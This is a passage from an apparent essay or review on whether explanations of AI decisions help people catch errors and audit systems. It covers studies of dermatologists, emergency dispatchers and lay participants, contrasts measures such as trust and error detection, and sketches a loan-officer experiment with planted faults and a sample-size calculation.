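The most encouraging result comes from *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which people judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. With the text alone, they were right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. Five ordinary kinds of explanation helped them recognise human writing, but none got them above 50% on AI writing. The researchers then collected people's decisions, trained a program to simulate how people respond to explanations, and used it to train a language model to write better ones. With these explanations, accuracy rose to 63.8%.

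The experiment also shows why developers should not test explanations on AI alone. When a language model replaced the human participants, it scored 76.4% with explanations from before the training, while people scored close to chance. A developer who relied on the language model's score would have thought the explanations already worked.

A gain of almost 14 percentage points is large for this field. But the training was meant to improve people's decisions, not to show how an AI system reached its own. An explanation could direct a reader to a telling phrase that played no part in the system's calculation. This would help someone who only wants the right answer, but would not let an auditor check the system.

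### Doctors and emergency dispatchers

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes expert dermatologists from a 2024 study, who were no more accurate with advice and explanations than with advice alone. Professionals might be expected to benefit more from an explanation than the public, because they know more about the cases they judge.

*Beyond AI advice* compares explained AI advice with a method in which people and the system judge each case independently and their answers are then combined. The analysis covers four datasets with 16 kinds of explanation, 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. Combining independent judgements was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 comparisons, and it raised dermatologists' accuracy by 3 percentage points. It was less accurate in a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute.

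The Swedish breast screening trial that Buijsman describes uses a similar arrangement. The arrangement protects people's judgement from bad advice because they reach a view before they learn what the system concluded. This may also be why a visible formula did no harm to people who had priced the flats beforehand. However, the arrangement improves decisions without making the system easier to inspect.

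In medicine, ignoring good advice can be as dangerous as following bad advice. *To explain or not to explain* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) discusses an AI system that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests. On recordings of old calls, the system recognised more of them, and sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than dispatchers without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

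The alerts did not show which part of the conversation triggered them, and many were false. Cardiac arrests account for less than 1% of calls, so false alarms are hard to avoid. If the system wrongly flagged 2% of the other calls, 10,000 calls would produce about 200 false alarms and fewer than 100 real ones. Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers ignored the alerts because they could not easily judge whether an alert was appropriate.

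Explanations might have helped the dispatchers tell real alerts from false ones, but the trial did not test this because neither group received any. Amann and colleagues also cite the experiments with flats as a warning that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Dispatchers have only moments to read an explanation, so the danger of overload would be at least as great for them.

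### Liking, trusting, predicting and catching errors

Much of the disagreement about whether explanations work comes from mixing up four measures. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experiments and sorts their measures into finer categories, which include all four.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What a good result can hide |
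|---|---|---|
| Liking | People rate how clear or satisfying the explanation is | The explanation may be false |
| Trust | People rate how far they would rely on the system | They may trust its wrong answers too |
| Predicting the system | People guess its output for a new case | They may predict a mistake without recognising it as one |
| Catching errors | Researchers count the wrong outputs that people reject | People may reject correct outputs as well |

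The experiments with flats show that good results on one measure do not guarantee good results on another. People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but people with a visible formula were worse at catching its large mistake. In the first experiment, people with the short formula also reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than those with the long hidden one, yet they followed it no more closely. People's reported trust may therefore not match how much they rely on the system.

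The result also depends on how researchers measure understanding. In *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein point out that asking people how much an explanation improved their understanding may give a different answer from testing them before and after. Someone who merely feels better informed would rate the explanation highly but do badly on the test.

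Tests of liking and trust don't measure any of the abilities that scrutinisability requires. Testing whether people can predict what the system will do measures whether they can follow its calculation, at least in general. Testing whether they catch errors is the best of the four tests because it comes closest to measuring whether they can check the calculation.

Even this measure can mislead, because people can reject a wrong answer without inspecting anything. In the experiments with flats, anyone who noticed that a flat had three bathrooms and one bedroom had reason to doubt the price, whether or not they had read the formula. A dermatologist may reject a wrong diagnosis because she knows what the mole is. To test scrutinisability, researchers also have to ask participants where the error is, and compare those who can see the path from data to decision with those who cannot.

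Many existing experiments could not have tested whether people find errors when they inspect a decision. Reinhard and colleagues found that a large number used mock-ups instead of working AI systems, so that the researchers could control how often the advice was wrong. Mock-ups are sensible for studying trust, but they have no calculation behind their answers, so an explanation has nothing to be faithful to and the user has no path to check. Wardatzky and colleagues describe a similar gap in research on recommender systems, where people who invent explanation methods mostly test the output without users, while people who study users often show them simulated explanations.

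### A study that would test scrutinisability directly

Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, recommend tasks in which people look for bugs or odd cases. A study of this kind could use the imaginary bank's loan formula and 40 applications. The researchers would leave 20 decisions as they were and plant one fault in each of the others, at different points on the path:

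- **Inputs:** the file includes a missed payment from an account in someone else's name.
- **Calculation:** the score comes from an old version of the formula.
- **Rule:** the formula takes points off for a long time in a job instead of adding them.

Loan officers would be divided at random into three groups. One would see only the application and the decision. Another would also see the full path from data to decision, with the source of each input, the current formula and every step of the calculation. The third would see a fluent letter giving the main reason for the decision. All the officers would mark the decisions they thought were faulty and say what was wrong.

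The researchers would have to count false alarms. Suppose the officers who see only the decision mark 10 of the faulty cases and 8 of the sound ones as faulty, while those with the letter mark 14 and 12. The officers with the letter catch four more faults but also raise four more false alarms, so the letter has made them more suspicious without making them better at telling the cases apart. If the officers with the full path mark only 4 sound cases and 14 faulty ones, and correctly identify the fault in 11 of them, they probably used the path to find those faults.

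Half of each group should process the applications and report anything that seems wrong, without being told to look for faults. Gregor and Benbasat's review suggests that many of them would not open the explanation unless something looked odd. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the benefit depends on being told to check.

The study would not need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of faults caught, researchers need about 384 judgements of faulty cases in each group:

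(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

With 20 faulty cases per person, this would take about 20 people. However, one person's answers tend to be similar, because some people are better at the task than others. If such differences account for a tenth of the variation, the study would need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many judgements, or about 56 people in each group. Testing officers with and without the instruction separately would double this to 112, or 336 in total. Each of the four experiments with flats had more participants than that, but loan officers are harder to recruit than members of the public.

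Researchers would have to repeat the study with applicants and auditors, since each group can check different things. An applicant would notice at once if their record included a stranger's missed payment, but might not notice an old version of the formula. Researchers could not display a neural network's path from data to decision in a way anyone could follow. But they could train the network on records with a known flaw, as LIME's developers did with photos of wolves in snow, and test whether people who receive an explanation can name the flaw.
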